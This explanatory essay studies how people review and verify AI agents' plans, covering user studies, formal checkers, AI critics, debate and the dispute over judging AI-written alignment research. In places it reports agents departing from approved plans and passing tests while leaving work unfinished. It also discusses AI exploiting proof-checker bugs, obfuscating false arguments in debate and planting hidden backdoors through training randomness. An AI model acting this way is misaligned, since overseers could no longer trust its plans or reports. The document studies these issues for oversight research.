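Felder and colleagues then built Waypoint, a tool that has the agent write its plan in a form that is easier to review. For each assumption, the agent gives its evidence or states that there is none. It also lists the sources it could not reach and the main decisions, with the alternatives it rejected. Each phase ends with acceptance criteria, which are conditions for counting the work as finished. The reviewer can comment on any passage, reject an assumption, add a criterion or edit the text, and the agent then revises the plan.

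Sixteen developers tried Waypoint, most with five years' experience or less. Each planned two features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager whose code they had never seen. One was a trash folder for restoring deleted bookmarks, and the other let users arrange the bookmarks in a list by hand. Each developer used Waypoint for one feature and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other. They stopped planning once they believed the agent could carry out the plan reliably.

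Review and revision took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes in plan mode, including the time the agent spent on revisions. Participants requested 21 rounds of revision with each tool, but they asked for different changes.

| Purpose of the comment or request | Waypoint | Plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, acceptance criteria or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| What the software should do | 15 | 7 |
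| How to build it | 6 | 7 |
| Clarification or more detail | 25 | 14 |
| Presentation of the plan | 7 | 12 |
| How the agent should work | 2 | 8 |
| Approval of a passage | 8 | 0 |

The format of a plan affects what reviewers pay attention to. With Waypoint, they spent less effort on making the plan readable and more on what the software should do and how to test it. Even so, seven of the 32 sessions contained no comments or requests.

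Participants were also more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan without further changes, rating their willingness at 3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38 in plan mode. They felt better able to judge the plan's assumptions, but their scores on a quiz did not differ significantly. The quiz had only three questions, two about the codebase and one about how the plan handled a particular requirement, so it could easily have missed a real gain in understanding.

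The extra confidence may still have been justified, because a reviewer who has added tests to a plan has some reason to trust it more, even without understanding the code any better. But the experiment did not measure whether participants trusted good plans more than bad ones, which lay reviewers of AI-written plans had largely failed to do.

Nobody wrote a plan from scratch either, so the experiment can't show whether 8 or 18 minutes of review saves any time.

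### Forty-eight implementations that passed

Agents later implemented all 32 accepted plans without human help. Felder and colleagues also had agents implement the features 16 times without a plan. All 48 implementations passed every test of the required behaviour.

For these two features, then, an agent could meet the tested requirements without anyone reviewing a plan. But each feature came with a ticket, a task description in which someone had already listed the requirements, what to leave out and what the result had to achieve. If the agent had been given only a one-line request for a trash folder, it would have had to guess more, and a reviewer would have had more to correct.

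The tests covered the database and the rules about who may see what, but not the screens that users see. In one case, an agent working from a plan-mode plan passed all the tests even though it stopped after the server side and left out the planned changes to the website and the mobile app. Its code also failed type checking, an automatic check that a program uses each kind of data consistently.

It is also hard to tell from the experiment how much review helped, because no agent implemented the first draft of a plan before the developer reviewed it. The drafts may have had no serious flaws to find, and if they did, nobody knows how many the reviewers removed. Implementing each plan both before and after review would show the difference.

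The best evidence in favour of review is what participants added to the tickets. One asked for deleted bookmarks to stay in the trash for 30 days and for the folder to show the days remaining, and the finished trash folder did both. An agent working from the ticket alone could not have known that this person wanted these features. The accepted plans reflected 111 of the 137 comments and requests. Felder and colleagues picked out 51 that they could check in the finished work, and the agents had followed 42 of them.

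Reviewers wrote very little. In the Waypoint sessions, they left 56 comments and edited the plan's text directly only twice. Someone who wants a 30-day limit can say so in a sentence and leave the agent to work out what has to change in the database, the server and the website. This is less work than writing the plan, at least for requirements the reviewer thinks of.

### From approval to merged code

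*Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) reports how often developers approve plans in everyday use of HULA, a tool that the software company Atlassian built for its own engineers. An engineer selects an issue, a description of a bug or a piece of work. HULA finds the files that need changing and drafts a plan for each one. The engineer can edit the plan or ask for another, and HULA writes the code only after the engineer approves. The engineer can then open a pull request, which submits the code to colleagues for review before they merge it into the product.

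According to Atlassian's *Introducing HULA*, engineers used the tool on 663 issues in two months.

| Stage | Issues | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer selects an issue | 663 | |
| HULA produces a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approves the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produces code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer opens a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| Colleagues merge the code | 56 | 59% |

Engineers approved 82% of the plans written by HULA, a coding agent, but only 56 of the 433 approved plans (13%) led to merged code. The high approval rate is therefore weak evidence that the plans were good. The plans that didn't lead to merged code weren't necessarily bad, since HULA may have written poor code from a good plan, and some engineers may have finished the work by hand. In a survey of Atlassian engineers, however, only 41% agreed that HULA's plans accurately matched the issue. Engineers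 had little to lose by approving a doubtful plan, since they could look at the code and abandon it.

In an earlier test, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues ran HULA without human help on 369 issues that Atlassian had already completed. On average, it found only 30% of the files that needed changing, compared with 86% on a public set of issues from open-source projects. The median Atlassian issue was about a quarter as long as the median public one. An omitted file is a kind of missing step, and a reviewer would need to know the codebase to notice it and add it. Today's agents are far better at finding the right files, but they too depend on what the issue says. Engineers told the researchers that they had to put more effort into writing detailed issue descriptions for HULA, so some of the work of specifying the task had moved to an earlier stage.

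### When agents depart from the plan

Approving a plan gives a person control only if the agent follows it. In the Karakeep experiment, agents followed 31 of the 33 checkable requests in Waypoint plans but only 11 of the 18 in plan-mode plans. Six of the seven failures in plan mode concerned tests, final checks or working in small increments. One developer, for example, had the agent add a last step to compare the result with every requirement in the ticket. The developer accepted the plan, but the agent skipped that step. The review itself may explain little of Waypoint's higher rate, since the tool also instructs the agent to check off the acceptance criteria as it works.

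Some developers rely on agents to do what the plan says. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. Five treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, so they could check the plan and spend less effort on the code.

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested how closely agents follow plans. The published version covers 21,120 runs, though Felder and colleagues cite it as a study of 16,991. In each run, an agent using one of four language models tried to fix a real bug. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and test the fix. In other runs, the researchers removed the whole plan or changed it by removing, adding or moving a phase.

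They score compliance from 0 to 1 as the geometric mean of three fractions:

- the share of planned phases that the agent carries out;
- the share that it carries out in the right order;
- the number of planned phases divided by the number of all phases planned or carried out.

An agent that finds the code, fixes it and stops gets three scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, or about 0.63 overall. Agents often skipped reproducing the bug. When the researchers' plan put the fix before that step, one model still followed the usual order. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced departures from it and raised the success rate.

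All four models fixed more bugs with the standard plan than with none, but overall, a plan with a phase missing gave worse results than no plan. Part of the harm came from formatting errors rather than strategy. When the plan left out reproducing the bug, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its commands in the wrong format in 349 cases, and many runs ended early.

Adding a sensible step to a plan could also make the results worse. DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs when the plan began with running the project's existing tests, probably because the long test output interfered with finding the fault. Many experienced developers would approve that step, since it is good practice for people. Judging a plan for an agent therefore requires some knowledge of the agent as well as software.

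The study is only indirect evidence about plan approval. Its plans were general procedures, the same for every bug, and no human reviewed them. The models it tested were also either small or now outdated. But the study suggests that a reviewer who approves an incomplete plan could make the agent perform worse than it would with no plan.

Users complain about departures from plans more often than about the plans themselves. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find 6,623 reports of AI agent failures in Reddit posts. In 11.5% of these reports, the agent had departed from an approved or expected course of action, while 1.8% concerned an unexpected or overcomplicated plan. One user who complained about a plan had spent a long time reviewing it because the agent kept proposing unnecessary parts, such as a new email service when one already existed.

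These percentages don't show how often each failure happens, because people post about what they notice and find annoying. A user who approves a plan with a missing step may later blame the agent's work instead of the plan. Mittal and colleagues also found that a broader group of failures, including departures from plans and ignored instructions, fell from 31% to 21% of monthly reports between January 2025 and June 2026. If agents are getting better at following plans, they will also follow the flawed parts more closely.

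### Drafting a plan together

Developers often produce part of a coding agent's plan as well as judging it. In interviews with Dhanorkar and colleagues, developers described writing plans jointly with the agent. They asked why it had proposed two classes where one might do, told it which of several approaches to take, and asked for more detail. One developer, whose agent kept missing the intended design, wrote the central piece of code and put it into the plan. Others divided the work into small, separately testable pieces themselves, so that the agent had fewer decisions to guess at.

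Developers had difficulty knowing how much to specify. One gave the example of a plan for a journey from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent may program exactly that and leave out a setting for how long to stop, which the software also needs. Experienced developers fill such gaps without thinking, and some of those interviewed found it hard to predict which ones an agent would miss. At some point, guiding the agent takes more effort than it saves.

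In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) studied writings from 2025 by four prominent early users of coding agents. All four decided the purpose, constraints and criteria for success before handing any work to an agent. Agents could draft a specification or suggest alternatives, but the humans made the decisions. In a 2026 survey of developers, Ververs and colleagues found that agents were much more involved, although humans remained accountable for the result.

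Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers supervise agents on their own projects and analysed discussions on Reddit. They found that developers concentrate their effort in planning, pass some of the supervision to other agents, and put guidance they keep repeating into reusable files. These files could make later reviews easier. If a developer writes down a network constraint from another team's wiki, for instance, the agent can take it into account in every later plan.

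Joint drafting suits developers who know part of the answer, because they can contribute what they know and the agent can fill in the rest. It helps less with the parts they don't know. One developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues said of unfamiliar code libraries, "I usually will have to trust the model." Another had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit".

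## Whether software and AI reviewers can supply the missing expertise

A developer who approves code in an unfamiliar language because it looks right lacks expertise, and so does the charity's manager, but they may not need to acquire it. A program could test the plan against fixed rules, a second AI could review it, or two AIs could debate it in front of the principal.

### Seventeen million lines that nobody had to read

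Mathematics has the clearest example of checking something without reading it. The mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Anthropic's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and released the proof on 20 November 2026. It is about 17 million lines long. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

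The communities could do this so quickly because the proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that a formal proof is checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The program accepts a proof of a statement only if every step follows the rules, and checking this requires no insight into why the proof works.

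Only one part of the certification required people who understand the mathematics: confirming that the formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's library, means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. That statement takes a few lines once the library has defined the Riemann zeta function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported it before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit one. Programs confirmed that the files compile without errors, that the theorem in them is exactly the library's statement, and that the proof is valid.

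Mathematicians knew that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was true before they could follow the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his own computer checks finished without errors on 21 November. The next day, his guide for human readers was a 265-page draft that still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove.

People who rely on a checker have to trust it, but in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's checker, and some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an AI do this unless somebody asked it to. Lean's users protect themselves by running a proof through several checkers written by different people. Two of the checkers that accepted the new proof come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false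 proof.

Even a perfect proof checker doesn't help if the code states the wrong theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, warns readers to run some tests before trusting such code. For around 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily have thought that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

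A plan for the charity would need an equally exact goal, such as "every donor who gave monthly before the move still does, nobody pays twice in any month, and the old account is closed". The manager could write that goal without knowing anything about card processing. A checker would also need a description of each step, and the manager could not write that without knowing how card processing works. Unlike the rules of logic, which are the same for every proof, the rules for moving card data depend on the processor and can change.

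### Translating a plan into logic

Language models can translate a plan from ordinary language into logic, and a program called a model checker can then examine every state that the plan passes through. A common choice is linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always" and F means "at some point". One rule for the charity would be

G (old account closed → new subscriptions active),

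which forbids the old account from ever being closed while the new subscriptions are inactive.

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on a simplified version of PlanBench, a standard set of planning problems. A language model translated each plan and its goal, and the model checker declared the plan valid or invalid. If the translation contained a syntax error, the plan stayed undecided. For comparison, the same language models also judged the plans directly.

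| Model | Method | Undecided | Accuracy on decided plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Translation and model checker | 34.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o | Direct judgement | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | Translation and model checker | 6.9% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 | Direct judgement | 0% | 99.6% |

GPT-5's 95.9% excludes the undecided plans, and counting them as errors would lower it to about 89%. Most of its errors were rejections of valid plans, which is safer than accepting invalid ones. Of the plans it accepted, 99.4% were valid.

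Both models did better without the translation into logic. The model checker doesn't make reasoning errors, so the mistakes came from the translation. In some cases GPT-5's translation passed the check but did not fully reflect what the original plan was meant to do. Formal checking verifies only the translation, and a principal who can't read the logic can't tell whether the translation matches the plan. The problems also described what every action requires and changes, which the charity's manager doesn't know. GPT-5's near-perfect score therefore shows that it can apply such facts when given them, but doesn't show whether it could supply them.

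A user can help with the translation, though. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that extracts rules from a user's request, translates them into logic and then back into ordinary language. The user ticks the rules that are right and sets a slider for how strictly each one applies. A model checker compares the AI's plan with the rules and reports any that the plan breaks, and the AI gets up to three attempts.

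Twelve people tried VeriPlan on two of three tasks: cooking for a dinner party, scheduling a week, and escorting members of a quarrelling family through a hospital. They rated the quality of the results higher with the full tool than with either a language model alone or a version that did not let them confirm the rules. Five gave up on that version after at most two attempts because it got their rules wrong and they could not correct it, and one said that it was "probably more efficient for me to just use my brain".

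The study measured how good the plans seemed to the participants, not how many were correct. Back-translation can also hide an error. For the rule "There is a dinner party on Wednesday 6:00PM", the paper gives the formula

G (Wednesday ∧ 6:00PM) → F dinnerParty.

The F allows the party to happen at any later time, so a plan that puts it on Thursday would satisfy the formula. A user who read the rule in English would have ticked it.

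The hospital task shows another limit. A counsellor must take three relatives to another room one at a time, and one of them can't be left alone with either of the others. In the paper's walk-through, the AI's first attempts fail, and the user relaxes a rule to 50% so that the counsellor can escort two people together. But the task can be solved without breaking any rules. The counsellor first takes the relative who can't be left with the others, then brings that person back when delivering the second. The model checker had reported only that particular plans broke the rules, but the user took this as a reason to weaken a hospital safety rule. One participant did learn from an AI plan that people could go back to the waiting room.

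More importantly, VeriPlan checks only rules that come from the user. The charity's manager would never have written a rule about transferring card numbers, so the five-step plan would have passed.

Other tools try to find missing steps without such a rule. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) had a language model go through household robots' plans one action at a time and move, remove or add actions where necessary. With Claude as the reviewer, ordering errors relative to reference plans fell from 16.48 to 9.47 per plan, but missing actions only fell from 10.28 to 10.17. Small models had written the plans, and actions worded differently from the reference probably counted as missing, so the numbers exaggerate how bad the plans were. Still, the reviewer was much better at reordering actions than at adding missing ones. Logical formulas helped little, since ordering errors rose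 only to 9.80 without them. The paper's formula for "heat water, add tea, serve" requires all three actions but allows them in any order.

In *GNNVerifier*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) use past plans as a source of expertise. Their checker represents a plan as a graph, with a node for each step and an arrow for each dependency. They trained it on sound plans that they had damaged by swapping tools, deleting steps or merging several steps into one. If a new plan directly links two steps that usually have others between them in past plans, the checker can treat the link as suspicious. Hao and colleagues argue that a language model can overlook such problems because each step reads well. In their example, a plan sends a poster to the tool meant for a chart, and the chart to the tool meant for the poster.

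A checker trained on records of a few hundred successful changes of payment processor might well flag that a proposed breakdown has no step for transferring the cards. The manager may not know that this step is needed, but the people whose work was recorded did. Such a checker can be built only for jobs that others have done often and recorded in a consistent form.

### How well AI models find planted errors

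A general-purpose AI has already been trained on a great deal of text about how people do things, so it might be able to review a plan without any special training. *STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 6,885 procedures from the how-to website wikiHow, each turned into several tasks. In one task, a step is replaced with a similar one from another procedure, and the model has to find the replacement. In another, the steps are shuffled, and the model has to restore the original order. In a third, the model is given only the goal and has to write the whole procedure.

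The table shows the results for GPT-5.6-sol, which wrote the most valid plans of the twelve models.

| Task | Score | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Write a whole plan | 92.1% | An AI judge finds no flaw that would prevent success |
| Write the next step | 79.7% | The same |
| Choose a missing step from four options | 73.6% | The original step |
| Find the planted wrong step | 66.5% | Its exact position |
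| Restore the order of shuffled steps | 63.0% | The exact original order |

The scores don't show that the model writes plans better than it checks them, which would reverse the usual assumption, because the two tasks are scored differently. The judge accepts any correct written plan, but a reordered plan counts as correct only if it matches the original exactly, even when two steps could just as well be swapped. The model restored the order of 86.8% of two-step procedures but only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps, which have at least 362,880 possible orders. Its answers for the long ones were usually close to the original.

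The reference answers are also imperfect. When three people examined a sample of the procedures, a majority judged 81.5% of them correct. The AI judge, a small model, agreed with the majority of human annotators on 82.5% of a sample of plans, so the 92.1% is approximate.

Even so, the best score for finding planted errors was 71.1%, from Gemini 3 Flash, and a reviewer that misses that many would not be enough on its own. Most of the tasks are everyday ones, and the model was told that exactly one step was wrong. Someone reviewing a real plan doesn't know how many errors it contains. The test of missing steps gives even more help, because it marks the gap and offers four options. The charity's manager might have passed it by recognising "transfer the card numbers" on a list. Models released since then may well do better, but StepBench does not test whether a reviewer notices an unmarked gap.

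Rahmani and colleagues compared how the models ranked on different tasks, where a rank correlation of 1 would mean that two tasks ranked them identically. The correlation with writing valid plans was 0.96 for restoring a plan's order and 0.93 for finding the wrong step. So models that write better plans are generally also better at judging them, much as Kruger and Dunning argued for people.

An AI model too weak to write a sound plan is probably also a poor reviewer of another AI's plan. A model strong enough to review the plan could probably have written a better one, so although its review is still useful, the principal might do better to have it write the plan instead.

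The correlation doesn't show that the two skills are the same, because the models ranged from very small to very large, and large models tend to be better at nearly everything. Two versions of one small model, Qwen3 4B, found almost the same proportion of wrong steps (49.7% and 49.9%), but one wrote valid plans 11.2% of the time and the other 57.3%. On procedures published in 2026, the models' average score for writing plans was 16.2 percentage points lower, while their score for finding wrong steps hardly changed.

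### Reward models as judges

Developers already use AI judges called reward models on a large scale. These learn from people's ratings to score an AI's answers. Balepur and colleagues tested six reward models on pairs of plans for maths and trivia questions that human participants had already compared. The models chose the plan that had helped people more in 51% to 60% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. They were better at predicting which plan people would prefer, scoring 53% to 67%.

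All six reward models did worse than chance at picking which of two plans helped an AI agent, scoring 35% to 43%. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the models had learned biases in human preferences that have nothing to do with helpfulness. A principal who lets such a model approve plans may be doing little more than automating their own taste. GPT-4o, which is not a specialised reward model, did slightly better than the human participants, at 59% in maths and 56% in trivia.

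### One alleged flaw at a time

An AI reviewer can act as a critic that explains specific flaws, as well as returning a score. If it flags to the charity's manager that the exported list contains no card numbers, so the new processor cannot charge anyone, the manager no longer has to search the whole plan for flaws. The manager can check that one claim by calling the old processor, and only has to recognise the missing step rather than think of it.

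Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers help. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues found that people who read an AI's critiques of summaries noticed flaws they would otherwise have missed.

It is harder to know what to conclude when a critic reports nothing. Suppose 40% of plans have a serious flaw and a critic finds 70% of those flaws without raising false alarms. If it reports nothing, the chance that the plan is flawed is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.60), or about 17%. That is much lower than 40%, but the manager can't calculate it without knowing how often the critic misses flaws. If the critic instead raises many false alarms, the manager must investigate each one or start ignoring them.

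An AI critic may also have the same gaps in knowledge as the planner. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gave agents tasks in which a hidden formal model determined whether each action was possible. Adding a critic did not improve the agents' results, though some of the language models were old, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The paper also cites earlier work in which plans got worse when a language model criticised its own output, but improved when a reliable external program checked them.

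*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AIs argue for different answers while a person judges. In one example, about where to go on holiday, one AI recommends Bali, the other objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the first replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller didn't have to think of passports, and can settle the question by checking how long an expedited one takes. In theory, a judge who can check only short arguments could settle any question in PSPACE this way, including whether a plan exists in classical planning, provided that both debaters play perfectly.

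Real debaters don't play perfectly, and in 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a way for a dishonest one to win, called the obfuscated-arguments problem. The dishonest debater splits a false claim into so many parts that nobody, including the debater, can locate the error. For example, a computer can quickly establish that a large number is not prime without finding any of its factors. A debater who insists that the number is prime can divide the possible factors into thousands of ranges and claim that each range contains none. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which. If the opponent says only that there must be a mistake somewhere, it sounds like an excuse to the judge, because a person could say the same about any long argument.

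An AI could defend a plan in the same way, with 200 reasons why it will work. If one reason is wrong and the critic has to guess which, the critic has a 1 in 200 chance of being right. A critic who knew about the flaw in the charity's plan, though, could easily point to it. The danger is greater for long plans in fields where even experts can't say exactly which step will fail.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks one and argues that its probability is too high or too low. The two repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

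Suppose the estimator gives each of the 200 reasons a probability of 99.5%. If the plan needs all of them and they are independent, the chance that it works is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. The estimator has cast serious doubt on the plan without naming the faulty reason. If the prover doesn't know where the error is either, it has no good way to show that any of the estimates is wrong.

The method's guarantee holds only if the conclusion is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change it much. The 200 reasons fail this requirement, because raising each probability from 99.5% to 99.9% would raise the plan's chance of success from 37% to 82%. An honest prover might therefore be unable to defend a sound plan of this kind. The prover would have to find a sturdier argument or a sturdier plan, for example one with a trial run or a second way to complete the riskiest steps. The guarantee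 is also a mathematical result about idealised debaters, and it assumes that people judge the simplest claims correctly.

### What the principal still has to supply

Someone has to decide which reviewer to trust, which again raises Socrates' question of how to tell a physician from a pretender. A principal can partly answer it by testing reviewers. The charity's manager could ask another charity for a plan that worked, delete a step, and see which AI reviewers flag the omission. The manager can do this without understanding card processing, given one sound plan, though a reviewer that passes may still miss other flaws.

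Using several reviewers helps most when they fail for different reasons. Lean's users prefer checkers written by different authors in different programming languages because the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. AI reviewers are harder to keep independent. If they learned from much the same text and miss the same errors, the manager would learn very little from their agreement.

No reviewer can look up what the principal wants or what only the charity's staff know. At best, it can notice that it needs this information, which AI models have often failed to do. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, gave models tasks that they should have declined because necessary information was missing. GPT-5 declined 40% of them, Gemini 3 Pro 43% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 19%, and they went ahead with the rest. The agents that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested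 recognised impossible tasks less than 10% of the time. These experiments tested planners rather than reviewers, and several of the planners are now outdated, but a reviewer that doesn't notice missing information would approve a plan just as readily.

The manager can compensate for this by asking the reviewer to list every fact about the charity that its verdict depends on. If the reviewer had assumed that all donors give monthly, the list would include that assumption, and the manager would see at once that it is wrong because some give once a year.

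## The dispute over judging research proposals written by AI

AI safety researchers have argued about the asymmetry most when the plan is a proposal for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Some of them hope that AI will do most of this research while people decide which of its proposals and results to accept. These people would know far more about their subject than the charity's manager knows about card processing, but if they accepted a flawed proposal, it could affect how companies build the next generation of AI.

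### Leike's case for evaluation

In 2022 Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, set out the argument in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. The aim was to build an AI that could help with alignment research, a more modest goal than solving the whole problem. If the AI produced most of the research, people could spend their time evaluating it, which Leike claimed is "a lot easier" than producing it.

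Leike gives examples from many fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Employers spend much less time assessing an employee's work than the employee spends doing it. If these assessments were uninformative, promotions would be close to random, and companies that skipped them would outcompete the rest.

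Most of these people judge something that already exists, so the examples have the same weakness as the 2018 assumption about judging outcomes. Leike also named exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell without a laboratory whether a pill contains the ingredients on its label, and the market is full of poor products. Writing your own signature is also easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours.

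The example closest to alignment research is peer review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Leike estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Two committees that judge the same paper agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time, but they would still agree 62.5% of the time if each accepted a quarter of the papers at random (0.25² + 0.75²). Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, and they see a finished paper with its results, which nobody has when approving a proposal.

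Leike acknowledged that evaluation may be much harder when someone has designed the work to mislead. For example, a malicious AI could plant a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. Leike also left open how much easier evaluating work is than doing it when there is no feedback from the real world. If reviewers can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

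### A strong claim and a weaker one

In an online discussion of an earlier post, Leike distinguished two versions of the claim. The strong version is that people can tell all good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. Rejecting some good proposals matters much less, because the AI can write more. Leike thought the strong version was probably false, but if it were true, training an AI on people's ratings of its proposals should be enough to get useful research from it.

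The weaker version is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. Leike was optimistic about this version. In the 2023 talk, Leike described the assistance as a series of levels. People can judge level-one work unaided, and level-two work with the help of an assistant that does only level-one work. For instance, a person may be unable to find the bugs in a large program but can confirm a bug once an assistant has pointed it out. Judging level-three work requires an assistant that does level-two work, and so on. Leike admitted that it is hard to know a task's level, and therefore when to trust the assistant.

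A principal who approves plans alone relies on something close to the strong version. They lose a few minutes if they turn down a sound plan, but the charity could lose its donations if they accept a bad one.

### What a buyer can check

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that Leike had ignored the main problem. If people select the proposals that look most promising, they also reward proposals that fool them. Wentworth doesn't think a clever reviewer can avoid this. He has also argued that most real-world problems lie outside NP.

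He later illustrated the point with office furniture. Anyone can check that a chair holds their weight and has a backrest. But he had often sat at a desk whose chair and screen put his neck at an awkward angle, and he noticed only when his neck began to hurt. Even then, the cause wasn't obvious. In his view, buyers can easily get the qualities they can check, but these rarely include all the qualities that matter to them.

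Others replied that people constantly benefit from things they could not have made. Someone who can't build a computer can still tell that it works, and can check a chair's most important property by sitting on it. This argument works well for things people buy, but a plan can fail because of a single property that nobody checked.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate between AI systems, disagreed with Wentworth about how common the problem is. He argued that recognising a good idea is far easier than having one in mathematics, physics and computer science, but only slightly easier in some other fields, where everything rests on complicated judgements. He placed alignment in between. Wentworth answered that evaluation is easy only in fields that have found precise definitions of what they study, and that alignment has not. Christiano replied that people can recognise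 a good definition much more easily than they can come up with one, and that saying recognition is not trivial is different from saying it is as hard as generation.

That distinction is sound, because a list of cases in which reviewers failed doesn't show that they would have done better as authors. But a principal deciding whether to rely on approval needs to know how often they will miss a serious flaw, and comparing judging with writing doesn't measure that. Judging a plan could be much easier than writing it and still be too hard for the principal.

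Wentworth also argued that of all the ten-page documents that would strike a reviewer as good alignment proposals, only a tiny fraction are actually good, because being good is an additional and demanding requirement. Christiano objected that, by the same reasoning, nearly all proposals written by people would be persuasive but bad. Wentworth answered that human authors know how they arrived at a proposal, so they can trust the process as well as the document. An AI may reach its proposal in a very different way and could more easily fake a line of reasoning that people find convincing.

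Christiano accepted that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work if the review is short. He expected good work to quickly become the easier option if the review is long and includes well-informed critics who point out holes. On this view, a principal who saves time by reviewing quickly is also easier to fool.

### An advantage that is real but small

People who accept that evaluation is easier can still doubt that the difference is large enough to matter. A researcher may need only a couple of hours to recognize a bad paper, but telling a good paper from one that is only plausible can take a field years, as psychologists found when many well-known results failed to replicate. If a proper review takes almost as long as the work, delegating the work saves little time.

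One critic in the discussion with Leike gave the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Cryptographers spent decades discovering the attacks that a good cipher has to withstand. The critic guessed that acquiring this knowledge took perhaps ten times as much effort as using it to design AES. Christiano still thought it obvious that recognising a good cipher is easier than designing one. Both claims could be true, but the example suggests that most of the effort may lie in learning what to look for, which both reviewers and authors have to do. The manager's difficulty with card data is a smaller example of the same problem.

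Leike argued against the pessimists that if alignment proposals were no easier to evaluate than to produce, someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to solve it again. The critic thought people were more likely to be convinced too easily, because informal arguments often look good but contain hidden flaws.

### Results, proofs and arguments

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argued that how hard research is to judge depends on the kind of research. In some work, progress means improving a number, such as how often a model gives in to a user's false belief. In what he calls normal science, researchers also have to decide whether an experiment was worth doing and what its results mean. He thinks people have a fairly good record of judging such work because they can test predictions with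 further experiments and check the mathematics with formal methods.

Conceptual research offers neither kind of check before people have to decide whether to rely on it, so they can only think about it and argue. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy and futurism, where disagreements persist much longer than in the experimental sciences. Some alignment research is conceptual too, such as identifying new threats or developing an overall strategy. He considers this part the hardest to hand over to AI, and suggests automating the experimental part first and using it to test better ways of evaluating conceptual work.

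He also distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. When researchers read a colleague's proposal, they usually have good reason to believe the colleague was trying to do good work. They have less evidence of this for an AI, so they have to rely more on the proposal itself.

Many ordinary plans combine these kinds of evidence. For example, moving one of the charity's donors first would produce a result before the manager had to approve moving the rest.

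Where a score exists, an AI can already do well without anybody judging its proposals in advance. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. The agents had up to 48 hours to train small models, see how they scored on several benchmarks, and try again. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

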